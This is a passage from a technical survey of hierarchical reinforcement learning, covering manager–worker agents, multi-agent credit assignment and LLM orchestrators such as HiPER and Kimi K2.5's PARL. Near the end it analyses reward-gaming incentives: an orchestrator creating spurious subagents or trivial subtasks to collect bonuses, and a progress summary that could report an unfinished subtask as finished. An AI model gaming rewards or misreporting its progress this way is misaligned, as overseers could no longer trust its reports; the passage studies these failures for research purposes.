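The flat baseline in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* was a recurrent network with roughly the same number of parameters as the hierarchy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline needed more than 300 million training steps to score 400 points, which corresponds to finishing the first room, and it stayed at that score until about 900 million steps. FeUdal Networks finished the first room in under 200 million steps, went on to several others and scored up to 2,600 points.

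The two agents also differed in ways that have nothing to do with goals. In this game, the manager's γ was 0.999 and the baseline's was 0.99. Training also passed gradients back through 400 steps for FeUdal Networks and only 40 for the baseline. On other Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues tried 100 steps for the baseline, which made it worse, and gave both agents' long-term estimates a γ of either 0.95 or 0.99. The results varied by game:

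| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks clearly better | Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar, Gravitar, Enduro, Frostbite |
| About equal | Hero, Space Invaders |
| Flat baseline better | Seaquest, Breakout, Alien |

The baseline did best with the lower discount factor γ on Seaquest and Breakout, which suggests that quick rewards matter more than long-term planning in those games. The best version of FeUdal Networks on Frostbite also used the lower γ, so giving more weight to distant rewards can't explain its large lead there.

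These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* that the official code is not public and that they found no independent version that reproduced the results.

### What Nachum and colleagues tested

Nachum and colleagues investigated why hierarchies beat flat agents on their four robot tasks. A hierarchy's manager makes decisions that last longer than a flat agent's and are more meaningful, such as choosing positions instead of joint forces. Each feature could help the agent learn from experience or collect it, which gives four possible benefits.

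The experiments began with HIRO, using positions as goals, and varied the manager period separately for training and for collecting experience. For training, any period longer than one step worked about equally well. For collecting experience, longer periods tended to help on three of the four tasks. But even a manager that changed its goal at every step often made progress, while the flat agent made almost none.

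In the next experiment, described earlier, a flat agent trained partly on the hierarchy's experience kept up with the hierarchy on three tasks. Only 30 per cent of the agent's data came from the hierarchy, but without that data, summing rewards over several steps wasn't enough for the agent to keep up.

They then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring:

- *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat policy on the task and another to reach randomly drawn positions. Every few steps, the system picks one of them at random, choosing the task policy 80 per cent of the time.
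- *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat policies on the task reward and switches between them at random.

Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Keeping one policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Neither method has a learned manager, so most of the hierarchy's advantage on these tasks seems to come from trying varied behaviours for long enough to reach new places.

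Nachum and colleagues acknowledge most of the result's limits. They tested only fixed manager periods and a few designs, and didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks. Their alternatives also kept some of the hierarchy's structure. Explore & Exploit still used hand-picked positions as goals, and both methods got worse when the policies shared one network.

### Hierarchy without exploration

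*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* questions Nachum and colleagues' conclusion because HIQL beats flat methods on fixed datasets, where the agent doesn't explore. Multi-step rewards can't explain HIQL's advantage either, since its value function learned from one step at a time.

Park and colleagues distinguish the benefit of summing rewards over several steps from the benefit of setting a nearby subgoal. Summing rewards shortens the chain of value estimates between an action and a distant reward, even for a flat policy. A nearby subgoal shortens the distance over which the policy has to choose well, even if the value function still learns step by step. A flat baseline with multi-step rewards therefore has only the first benefit.

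Subgoals also make better use of the data. A recorded action is more likely to be a good way to reach a place the agent visited soon afterwards than a good way to reach a distant goal. HIQL trains its worker to reach these nearby places, so the worker has many good examples to learn from.

*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* uses this idea to train a flat policy called SAW. The method first trains a helper policy to reach nearby subgoals. It then trains SAW to act as the helper would for subgoals taken from the data, giving more weight to those that bring the agent closer to the final goal. After training, SAW acts alone, with no manager. These are some of the success rates, in per cent with standard deviations:

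| Task | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 91 ± 2 | 90 ± 3 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 49 ± 4 | 46 ± 4 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 12 ± 4 | 35 ± 4 |
| Four-legged robot using images, large maze | 53 ± 9 | 82 ± 4 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 3 ± 1 | 4 ± 2 |

SAW scored higher on 14 of the 20 datasets and was at most 3 percentage points behind on the others. One of its largest leads, on a single-cube task, depended partly on special settings. On these tasks, the agent doesn't need a hierarchy when it acts, but subgoals are still useful in training.

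### Results from NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, and successful games often last between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Henaff and colleagues trained agents on it for 30 billion steps. In their system, SOL, the manager chooses between two workers, one rewarded for the game score and the other for regaining health, and decides how long each one acts. All the policies share a network only 3 per cent larger than the flat agent's.

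Henaff and colleagues used three baselines to separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the extra reward. One flat agent learned from the score alone, and another from the score plus a tuned bonus for health. The third baseline had a hierarchy but no health reward. All three reached about the same level, and SOL did better. They point out that a constant reward for health discourages fighting and exploring. SOL's manager can instead use the health reward only when the agent needs to recover.

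The same pattern appeared in a smaller test, where the agent has to fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal when its health is low. The three baselines levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. In another version, the system learned the extra rewards itself, and each worker earned them for visiting states that set it apart from the other workers. This version learned more slowly but reached similar final results, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on rewards chosen by the designer.

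Henaff and colleagues also found that flat agents could solve every standard maze in a set called PointMaze if trained for long enough. To find a difference, the researchers had to build a new maze in which the agent must first move away from the goal. SOL solved this maze in about 70 per cent of attempts, and the other agents never solved it.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) extends SOL so that the manager sets the weights of several rewards for a single worker. The rewards are for revealing more of the map, returning to earlier levels, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. Over 40 billion steps, the system learned more slowly than the baselines at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher return.

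Matthews and colleagues varied the manager's discount factor, γ, to test whether the manager helped by looking further ahead. A flat agent's return improved as γ rose to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values. The manager's γ made little difference, and the hierarchy with a manager γ close to 0.99 still beat the flat agent at 0.9995. They therefore attribute the hierarchy's gain to exploration.

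The test makes the manager's long view an unlikely explanation, but the worker's γ was 0.999 throughout, so a reward 1,000 steps away kept 37 per cent of its value. The worker may therefore have done some of the long-term learning itself. The comparison with flat agents is also incomplete. Matthews and colleagues tested flat agents with each extra reward separately and with all of them together, because testing all 81 combinations of weights would have taken too much computation. A flat agent given the reward for returning to earlier levels also entered a side branch of the dungeon far more often, but only the hierarchy regularly explored both that branch and the deeper part of the main one.

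### Where hierarchy is likely to help

Klissarov and colleagues expect hierarchy to be most useful when a task breaks down into parts that the agent can reuse and recombine. In their comparison to programming, a programmer with unlimited time and a single task might get the fastest program by writing in assembly language, but a library of functions saves work over many programs. Similarly, skills have to help enough on later tasks to justify the effort of discovering them. Skills can also help an agent that plans with a learned model, because the agent needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so errors build up less.

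A poor decomposition can also make exploration worse, and it may not be obvious in advance that a decomposition is poor. Johnson and Weitzenfeld set subgoals by hand at the doorways and the goal of their four-rooms maze, which seems a natural choice. Learning took about twice as long as when the system chose where options ended, and the final path had 43 steps instead of 32. They suggest that the fixed subgoals stopped the agent from trying different options in the same place.

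According to the survey, hierarchies also typically give up some final performance to learn from less experience. In the 2026 NetHack results, by contrast, the hierarchy learned more slowly at first but performed better in the end.

### Holding one goal fixed

A designer can check whether the worker responds to its goals by giving it one goal for a whole episode, then repeating this with other goals. If the worker behaves the same way every time, it is ignoring the goals.

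In the submarine game Seaquest, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the goals that the manager set during play, then gave the worker one of them for an entire episode and plotted where the submarine went. The submarine went to different areas or made different manoeuvres depending on the goal, and one goal made it swim up for air. In a simulated pool with a hidden platform, they held each randomly drawn goal fixed for 200 steps, and the agent followed a different path for each.

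These tests show that the worker had learned to respond to goals, although they cover only a few examples. They don't show that the manager chose the right goal at the right time.

Another experiment tested whether the trained system could adapt to shorter actions. The agents had trained with every action repeated four times. Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the repetition, made the manager's horizon and memory intervals four times as long, adjusted the discount factors and continued training. On every game they tried, the transferred system learned better than one trained from scratch and beat all the other agents. The flat baseline benefited from transfer only on Ms. Pac-Man. These results fit the idea that the manager had learned where to go separately from how to get there. But the worker was transferred too, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the manager contributed.

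### Swapping or randomising goals

A designer can test the manager's choices by replacing its goals, in otherwise normal episodes, with goals it set in other episodes. Completely random goals are less suitable because they may be unlike any the worker saw in training, and the worker could fail for that reason alone.

If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the worker is ignoring the manager. If the behaviour changes but the return doesn't, the worker follows its goals, but the manager's choice of goals makes little difference to the return. If the return falls, the trained agent depends on the manager's choices. A flat agent might still do just as well, since the return may have fallen only because the worker was trained with a manager and never learned to act without one.

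Swapping goals after training also can't show whether the manager helped the agent explore during training. To test that, the designer would have to randomise the manager's choices throughout training. Switching Ensemble similarly picks among its policies at random while collecting experience.

### Recording subgoal success and task progress separately

For each manager period, a designer can record whether the worker reached its subgoal and whether the agent made progress on the task. Suppose that 100 periods give these results:

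| | Progress | No progress | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subgoal reached | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Subgoal missed | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The worker reaches 75 per cent of its subgoals, but reaching them doesn't predict progress. The agent makes progress in 53 per cent of the periods when the worker reaches the subgoal and 60 per cent of those when it misses.

In the 35 periods when the worker reached its subgoal without making progress, the subgoals may have been trivial or led the wrong way. In the 15 periods when it made progress but missed its subgoal, the subgoals may have been in the right direction but too far away, or the worker may have been following the task reward instead.

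The difference between 53 and 60 per cent could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 11 percentage points even if the periods are independent.

The lack of a positive correlation also doesn't prove that the subgoals are useless. Suppose that the same 100 periods include some on open floor and some in narrow passages:

| Situation | Progress when subgoal reached | Progress when subgoal missed |
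|---|---:|---:|
| Open floor | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Narrow passages | 22 of 55 (40%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| All periods | 40 of 75 (53%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

In both situations, the agent makes progress more often when the worker reaches its subgoal. This isn't visible in the totals, because most misses happen on open floor, where progress is easy anyway.

How the designer measures progress also matters. Fetching a key may take the agent away from the door it has to open, so a designer who measured distance to the door would count this as no progress. Using the manager's value function could avoid this problem, but any error in that function would then affect both the choice of subgoal and the judgement of whether it helped.

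A better test of whether the subgoals cause progress is to replace them in randomly chosen periods and compare the task return that follows with the return after periods in which they were kept. Because the periods are chosen at random, the two groups should contain similar proportions of open floor and narrow passages.

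## One manager directing several learning workers

A manager can also direct several workers that act at the same time, such as a team of robots. It then has to decide which subgoals to set and which worker gets each one. In most such systems every worker is still learning, though in Guo and colleagues' drone experiments the workers were fixed controllers.

With ten workers and six possible subgoals, there are about 60 million ways to assign them. Many of these duplicate effort. If three workers each pick one of three targets at random, they cover all three only 22 per cent of the time. Practice alone may not fix this, because two workers that share a network and receive the same observations have the same probability of choosing each target. With two targets, they choose different ones at most half the time.

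The manager's problem is also less stable when several workers are learning at once. Suppose a task succeeds only if three workers all reach their subgoals. When each worker succeeds half the time, a good assignment works in 12.5 per cent of attempts. Once each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the same assignment works in 73 per cent. A failure doesn't show which worker missed its subgoal, or whether the assignment was wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two credit assignment problems in manager–worker systems, one across time and one between the levels. Having several workers adds a third problem, which is how to divide credit among them.

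### Workers who coast on a shared reward

The simplest way to reward a team is to give every worker the total task reward. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that a badly behaved worker then earns reward for what its teammates do well. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls the resulting failure the "lazy agent" problem.

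According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can start when one agent learns a useful policy and a second agent's exploration would disturb it. Suppose worker A collects 10 parcels per episode while worker B stands still. When B starts to explore, it finds 1 parcel but gets in A's way, and A collects only 8. With practice, B could collect 6 without disturbing A. This is B's reward under three schemes:

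| B's behaviour | Parcels, A / B | Shared reward | Individual reward | Average of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stands still | 10 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Explores | 8 / 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Works skilfully | 10 / 6 | 16 | 6 | 11 |

With the shared reward, B's first attempts at exploring lower its reward from 10 to 9, so training pushes it back towards standing still. With the individual reward, exploring raises B's reward from the start, but B is not penalised for the 2 parcels A loses as a result. With the average of the two, B's reward is at first the same whether it explores or stands still, and any more weight on the individual reward would favour exploring.

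The shared reward doesn't make idleness the best policy for B, since working skilfully would bring it 16. B coasts because it fails to learn the better policy, not because it would rather avoid the effort, as a human employee might. Subtracting the 10 parcels A would have collected alone gives B a reward of 0 for idling, −1 for its first attempts and 6 for skilful work. These rewards measure B's contribution exactly but still penalise its first attempts.

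Such a correction does remove noise. Suppose B now adds 1 parcel without disturbing anyone, and A's total varies with a standard deviation of 3. B would need about 72 episodes of working and 72 of standing still before the difference in the average shared reward exceeded two standard errors. With nine such teammates whose totals vary independently, B would need about 648 of each. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that agents have trouble telling a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment.

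Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to train a network to split the team's value function into one part per agent, which improved results in a range of tasks where agents saw only part of the environment. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, instead estimate whether an agent's observations have a causal relation to the team reward, and penalise agents for which they find none. This improved the team's performance and the agents' individual abilities. They also observed that a team can solve a task without all its members learning to cooperate, so some agents may be coasting even when the team scores well.

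Shared rewards don't always need such corrections. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, cites StarCraft results in which agents trained on the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with estimates of their individual contributions. The agents trained on the team reward shared their parameters, which may have helped, because one agent can't easily fall behind in learning when all of them use the same network. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) found that the reward signal in a team grows stronger as its members improve.

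### Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies

Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, give the task reward only to the manager. In their system, FMH, the manager sends each worker a message that selects the worker's reward function. With three objects in a room, for example, there are three possible messages, each of which sets the worker's reward to the negative of its distance from a different object. The designer fixes what each message means, and the manager learns which to send.

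Ahilan and Dayan compare the manager's task to the *principal–agent problem* in economics. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to do something, but the agent has its own interests and often knows things the principal doesn't. The principal therefore has to find terms that make it in the agent's interest to do what the principal wants. FMH's manager similarly has to find rewards that lead its workers to complete a task whose reward they never receive.

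The manager's position is much easier than an employer's, though. Its messages determine almost everything its workers are rewarded for, and the manager gives up nothing by rewarding them. Workers also can't misreport their results, because a fixed formula calculates their rewards. The closest thing to a conflict of interest is that one task penalizes the workers, but not the manager, for collisions. Ahilan and Dayan suggest principal–agent theory for studying cases where interests diverge further, and leave open how a manager could motivate workers to share information.

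#### Sending workers to their targets

In the first task, a "speaker" sees the colour of the target landmark but can't move or see the "listener". The listener can move and sees the landmarks, but doesn't know which is the target. FMH makes the speaker the manager and the listener the worker. The flat baselines, DDPG and MADDPG, give both agents the shared task reward. DDPG trains each agent only on its own observations and actions, while MADDPG also trains it on the other agent's.

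With several listeners, each has its own randomly chosen target, and the speaker sends each a separate message. These are the average rewards after 100,000 episodes of training, divided by the number of listeners. Values closer to zero are better, and the last column is for listeners that simply move to the centre of the landmarks:

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Move to centre |
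|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

MADDPG did slightly better than FMH on the two smallest versions. With five or more listeners, MADDPG was at best slightly better than moving to the centre, while FMH still worked. With ten listeners, FMH was still improving when training ended. Each worker's reward depends only on its own distance, but the manager learns from the average result for the whole team, so it is now the manager that has to work out which of the ten messages was wrong.

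For the first 10,000 episodes of FMH's training, only the workers learned, while the untrained manager sent messages more or less at random. The manager also had to keep each message in force for eight steps of a 25-step episode. FMH still beat both baselines without this pretraining, but it did only about as well as MADDPG when the manager could change its message at every step. Holding messages for longer didn't help MADDPG.

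The comparison favours FMH because the designer had already tied each message to a landmark, whereas the baseline agents had to learn their own code from the shared reward. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of predefined message meanings. Ahilan and Dayan limit their claim to cases where the manager has an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

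#### Dividing targets between workers

Each listener in the first task had its own target, so duplication wasn't a problem. In the second task, three workers had to cover three green landmarks and ignore three decoys, and only the manager could see the colours. FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and the baselines' agents collided more than four times as often as FMH's. Part of the difference in collisions may be because FMH penalised only the workers that collided, while the baselines penalised the whole team.

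Ahilan and Dayan also trained a team in which one worker was lighter and therefore faster than the others. They tested the team with two targets nearby and one far away. The manager sent the fast worker to the distant target every time, although nobody had programmed this rule.

A team can also divide up subgoals without a central manager. *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives every agent its own manager and worker. Another network, trained on the team's reward, combines the managers' estimates of each subgoal's value, so the managers learn to choose subgoals that suit the team. The designer lists the possible subgoals in advance, and the workers train before the managers.

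### Paying workers their supervisor's advantage

FMH requires a designer to write a reward for every message. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adapting HAAR's idea of rewarding a worker according to its manager's advantage. In their system, HiMPo, neighbouring workers exchange messages, and the manager sends each worker a goal, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. In the two-level version, each worker's reward has the same form as HAAR's, but it uses the task reward that this worker collected and the manager's estimate of this worker's future return.

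Suppose a goal lasts five steps, γ is 0.99 and two workers each stay at a value of 10. If one collects a reward of 2, its advantage is 2 + 9.9 − 10 = 1.9, which is divided over the five steps to give it 0.38 per step. If the other does nothing, it gets −0.02 per step, however well its teammate does.

HiMPo can also have sub-managers, each responsible for a group of workers. A sub-manager's reward combines the top manager's advantage with the task reward collected by the worker that received the goal.

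#### When the worker's objective matches the global one

Marzi and colleagues prove that a worker policy that maximises this reward also maximises the global objective, which they define as the expected task return of each worker. The proof has several conditions:

- *The other levels stay fixed while one level improves.* Marzi and colleagues train all levels at once to use less experience, and cite HAAR's evidence that this does no harm. That evidence came from a single maze.
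- *Discount factors are close to 1 and goals last only a short time.* Both levels use 0.99, and goals in the main foraging task last five steps. But as in HAAR, the worker discounts more often than the manager, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 to the worker and 0.82 to the manager.
- *The workers are interchangeable.* They must have the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards, and they share one policy. This is reasonable for a swarm of identical robots, but not for a team with one fast member.
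- *The hierarchy stays the same during an episode.* In one experiment, robots change sub-manager when they move to another part of the map, and the proof treats them as if they had kept the first one.

Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem concerns the best policy for all workers to share, which training may not find. Suppose each of ten workers can eat an item for a reward of 1, or deliver it, which later brings every worker 0.3. The best shared policy is to deliver, because each worker then gets 3. But HiMPo's updates use each worker's own reward. Whatever the others do, a worker gains 0.3 by delivering and 1 by eating, so an update based on its own reward favours eating. A fully shared reward would favour delivering, which adds 3 to the team's total, while eating adds 1.

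#### Results with individual and mixed rewards

The main test is close to this example. Ten agents forage on a grid, where they can eat food for an immediate reward or deliver it to a landmark to make the episode last longer. Marzi and colleagues varied the workers' reward and measured the average return, with standard deviations over eight runs:

| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
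| Supervisor's advantage | 1,467 ± 183 | 1,221 ± 138 | 1,168 ± 155 |
| Advantage plus own task reward | 1,682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Own task reward only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

The mixed reward had the highest average on the easy map but did no better than the task reward alone on the hard map. There, all the flat and hierarchical baselines in the main comparison also learned to eat for themselves. HiMPo's workers learned to deliver, so individual rewards didn't prevent cooperation here.

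The difference in discounting may explain part of this. An episode initially lasts 100 steps, and an early delivery pays off only after that. The manager's estimates give rewards that far ahead more than twice as much weight as the worker's own discounting does. A flat agent with a γ of 0.998 would have looked about as far ahead as HiMPo's manager, but every agent in the comparison used 0.99.

The choice of workers' reward mattered much less when three to seven robots had to explore a map with three high-reward areas. With seven robots, all three worker-reward schemes gave average returns between 117 and 121. The sub-managers' reward mattered more. When it excluded the individual worker's task reward, the average return fell to 67, because a sub-manager then received the same reward for every goal it had set during that period.

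On three StarCraft maps, where every agent receives the same task reward, two flat methods did best. HiMPo did best among the methods that use a graph of the agents, but the task reward in its formula went even to workers that had contributed nothing. Marzi and colleagues note that the manager then has to estimate each worker's contribution implicitly. HiMPo therefore depends largely on individual rewards from the environment to keep workers from coasting.

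### When the workers are parts of one body

*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar structure to a single simulated robot. Each worker controls one limb, and sub-managers coordinate groups of limbs, such as a leg. The subgoal reward measures how well a limb's state aligns with its command. Every level also gets the task reward, because intermediate levels could otherwise settle on poor behaviour that satisfied their commands.

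The system combines the rewards of all nodes at the same level into one return, so nodes don't receive individual credit as they do in HiMPo. This may matter less for the parts of one robot than for a team of separate agents, since a leg that stops moving usually makes the robot fall. Each level is trained with an evolutionary algorithm. According to the paper, such an algorithm is less likely than gradient methods to get stuck when good commands go unrewarded because workers fail to carry them out.

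On a humanoid and a two-legged walker, the full system did better than a flat network in which neighbouring limbs exchanged information. On two robots that need less coordination, it did about equally well. A version with the hierarchy but no exchange between limbs performed poorly overall, so the manager's commands didn't replace communication between workers. These results are averages over four runs.

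### Whether the split preserves the best solution

Formal results on feudal learning mostly show that it converges, which is weaker than showing that it reaches the best overall policy. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos) treats the manager and a single worker as two linked decision problems. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that small changes in the worker's policy cause only small changes in the manager's problem, and that Q-learning still converges in an environment that changes but eventually settles. Both levels therefore converge to the correct solution of their own problems. A later version, *Reinforcement learning in convergently non-stationary environments* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2025), proves convergence for Q-values stored in tables.

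A convergence proof for one worker doesn't cover several workers, because each one's environment can include others that are still learning. Convergence also doesn't establish whether the subgoals were worth pursuing, as Manenti and Iannelli's equilibrium result showed for one worker.

A recursively optimal worker ignores the value of the state in which its subtask ends, as in the two-door example. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) also describes this weakness. In a team, the value of that end state includes its effect on other workers. Suppose a robot saves 2 steps by leaving its crate in a doorway, and a teammate then has to walk 6 extra steps to get round it. The first robot's behaviour is optimal for its own subtask, but the team loses 4 steps overall.

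The split preserves the best solution if the manager can issue commands that lead to the best joint behaviour when each worker responds in its own best way. Ahilan and Dayan illustrate this with a small game in which two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Players who choose at random succeed half the time. If one player becomes the manager and rewards the other only for choosing A, the other chooses A, the manager chooses B, and they always succeed.

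The manager does this by rewarding a particular action, which would be micromanagement in a longer task. Ahilan and Dayan therefore usually prefer goals that specify a more distant state. The worker can then choose its own route, though that route may get in a teammate's way.

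## Training language models to delegate to subagents

Language-model agents act by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a search engine, and they read the results before their next step. They can also state a subgoal in ordinary words, such as "find out when the bridge opened", so the designer doesn't have to define a goal space in advance. In the simplest hierarchy, the same model writes the subgoals and carries them out. In others, an *orchestrator* hands subtasks to *subagents*, which are separate models or copies of the same model, and which report back when they finish.

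It is harder to tell whether a worker has reached a goal stated in words, because no simple formula measures the distance to it.

### One model in both roles

*HiPER* trains a single model to write three things in order at every turn: a decision to keep or replace its current subgoal, the subgoal itself (copied if kept), and an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoals might be to find the cup, clean it and put it away.

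There is no subgoal reward, and all three decisions learn from the task reward. The credit for keeping or switching depends on this difference:

gain = V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)

V_high is the expected return if the model writes a new subgoal now, and V_low is the expected return if it continues with the old subgoal o. Suppose the gain from switching, V_high − V_low, is 0.5 and the model had a 20 per cent chance of switching. If it switches, the decision gets a credit of (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4, which makes switching more likely next time. If it keeps the old subgoal, the credit is (0 − 0.2) × 0.5 = −0.1, which makes keeping it less likely.

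This resembles option-critic's termination rule, which tended to shrink options to a single step because it compared the current option with the best one. V_high instead averages over all the subgoals the model might write, including some that are worse than the current one, so keeping a good subgoal can have a higher value than switching. During training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the model switched more and more often at first, then learned to keep a subgoal for several steps.

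*HiPER* compares the method with four flat ones on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These are the success rates, in per cent, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 68.2 ± 1.8 | 82.8 ± 1.1 | 51.5 ± 2.9 | 68.7 ± 5.1 |
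| RLOO | 69.7 ± 2.5 | 75.5 ± 4.6 | 52.1 ± 6.7 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| GRPO | 71.1 ± 8.2 | 85.4 ± 2.0 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 67.4 ± 4.5 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |
| HiPER | 95.3 ± 1.4 | 97.4 ± 1.6 | 71.4 ± 9.0 | 83.3 ± 0.9 |

The lead is clear except for the smaller model on WebShop, where results varied a lot between runs. With the larger model, one of the biggest gains over GiGPO was on tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, where the success rate was 95.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for GiGPO. The flat methods used a different prompt format, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training method.

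A worker that isn't rewarded for reaching subgoals can't earn reward by reaching them in ways that don't help with the task. But the model could earn the same task reward if its subgoals had nothing to do with its actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues had this concern about goals in FeUdal Networks. *HiPER* presents example transcripts and the switching pattern as evidence that the subgoals are meaningful. Swapping in subgoals from other episodes would test this more directly.

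*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model for both roles, but it does reward the worker for subtasks. The worker gets a reward of 1 for the step that completes a subtask and 0 for any other step, while the manager learns from the task reward. The same model also keeps a short written summary of progress within each subtask. The worker sees this summary instead of the full history, and the manager sees only the final version. This comes close to Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding and information hiding, but it makes the manager dependent on the summary. If the summary describes an unfinished subtask as finished, the manager will plan its next step as though the subtask were done.

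The system, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, succeeded on 97.0 per cent of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.9 per cent for the best earlier method. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it scored 75.2 against 65.1. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this improvement. The model first learned to imitate expert demonstrations that another language model had divided into subtasks, and Zhen and colleagues report that imitation alone beat the earlier methods. Reinforcement learning then used a fixed dataset, so the worker couldn't try new ways to collect subtask reward.

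### An orchestrator with frozen subagents

A designer can also train only the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems up to 4 May 2026 and found that the clearest public example of this was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model. OpenAI and Anthropic describe products in which agents work in parallel, but don't disclose whether they trained the coordination.

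*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the training method, called PARL. The orchestrator has one tool for creating a subagent with a name and a written description of its role, and another for giving it a task. Each subagent works separately and returns a single message. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task.

The subagents are fixed versions of the model from earlier in training, and only the orchestrator learns. Kimi Team chose this setup because training both levels together tends to be unstable, and because credit is hard to assign when the final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well. PARL therefore treats the subagents' messages as part of the environment, like the results of a web search. To save computation, training starts with small subagents and moves on to larger ones.

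The training tasks also encourage delegation. They include searching many independent sources and analysing long documents, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The orchestrator's prompts don't include instructions to use subagents.

Puppeteer, another system in Zhang's survey, also assigns credit to the orchestrator's decisions, so there are fewer decisions to consider when identifying which ones led to the result.

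### Kimi's reward and two ways it can fail

The orchestrator's reward in PARL is:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf measures success on the task, r_parallel is a bonus for creating subagents, and r_finish is a bonus for the share of subtasks they complete. During training, Kimi Team reduces the bonus weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero.

The first bonus is meant to prevent what Kimi Team calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator goes back to doing everything itself. The second is meant to prevent *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents to collect the first bonus without really dividing the work.

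A made-up example shows how these failures arise. Suppose r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator creates subagents, and both weights are 0.2. The last three columns give the average reward:

| Orchestrator's behaviour | Task success | Subtasks finished | No bonuses | Creation bonus only | Both bonuses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Works alone | 50% | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divides the work badly | 40% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
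| Works alone, but gives subagents vague tasks | 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Works alone, but gives subagents trivial tasks | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Divides the work well | 70% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Without bonuses, an orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide the work earns more reward by working alone, so training discourages delegation before it becomes useful. With the bonus for creating subagents, dividing the work poorly earns more than working alone, but assigning vague tasks earns even more. Adding the bonus for finished subtasks makes a poor division earn more than vague tasks.

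Trivial tasks still earn more reward than the poor division in this example, because subagents always finish them. Kreidieh and colleagues' manager had a similar incentive to set subgoals that were too easy, since it received a share of its worker's return. Reducing the weights to zero removes the orchestrator's incentive to assign trivial tasks by the end of training. But if the weights fall before the orchestrator has learned to divide the work well, it may go back to working alone.

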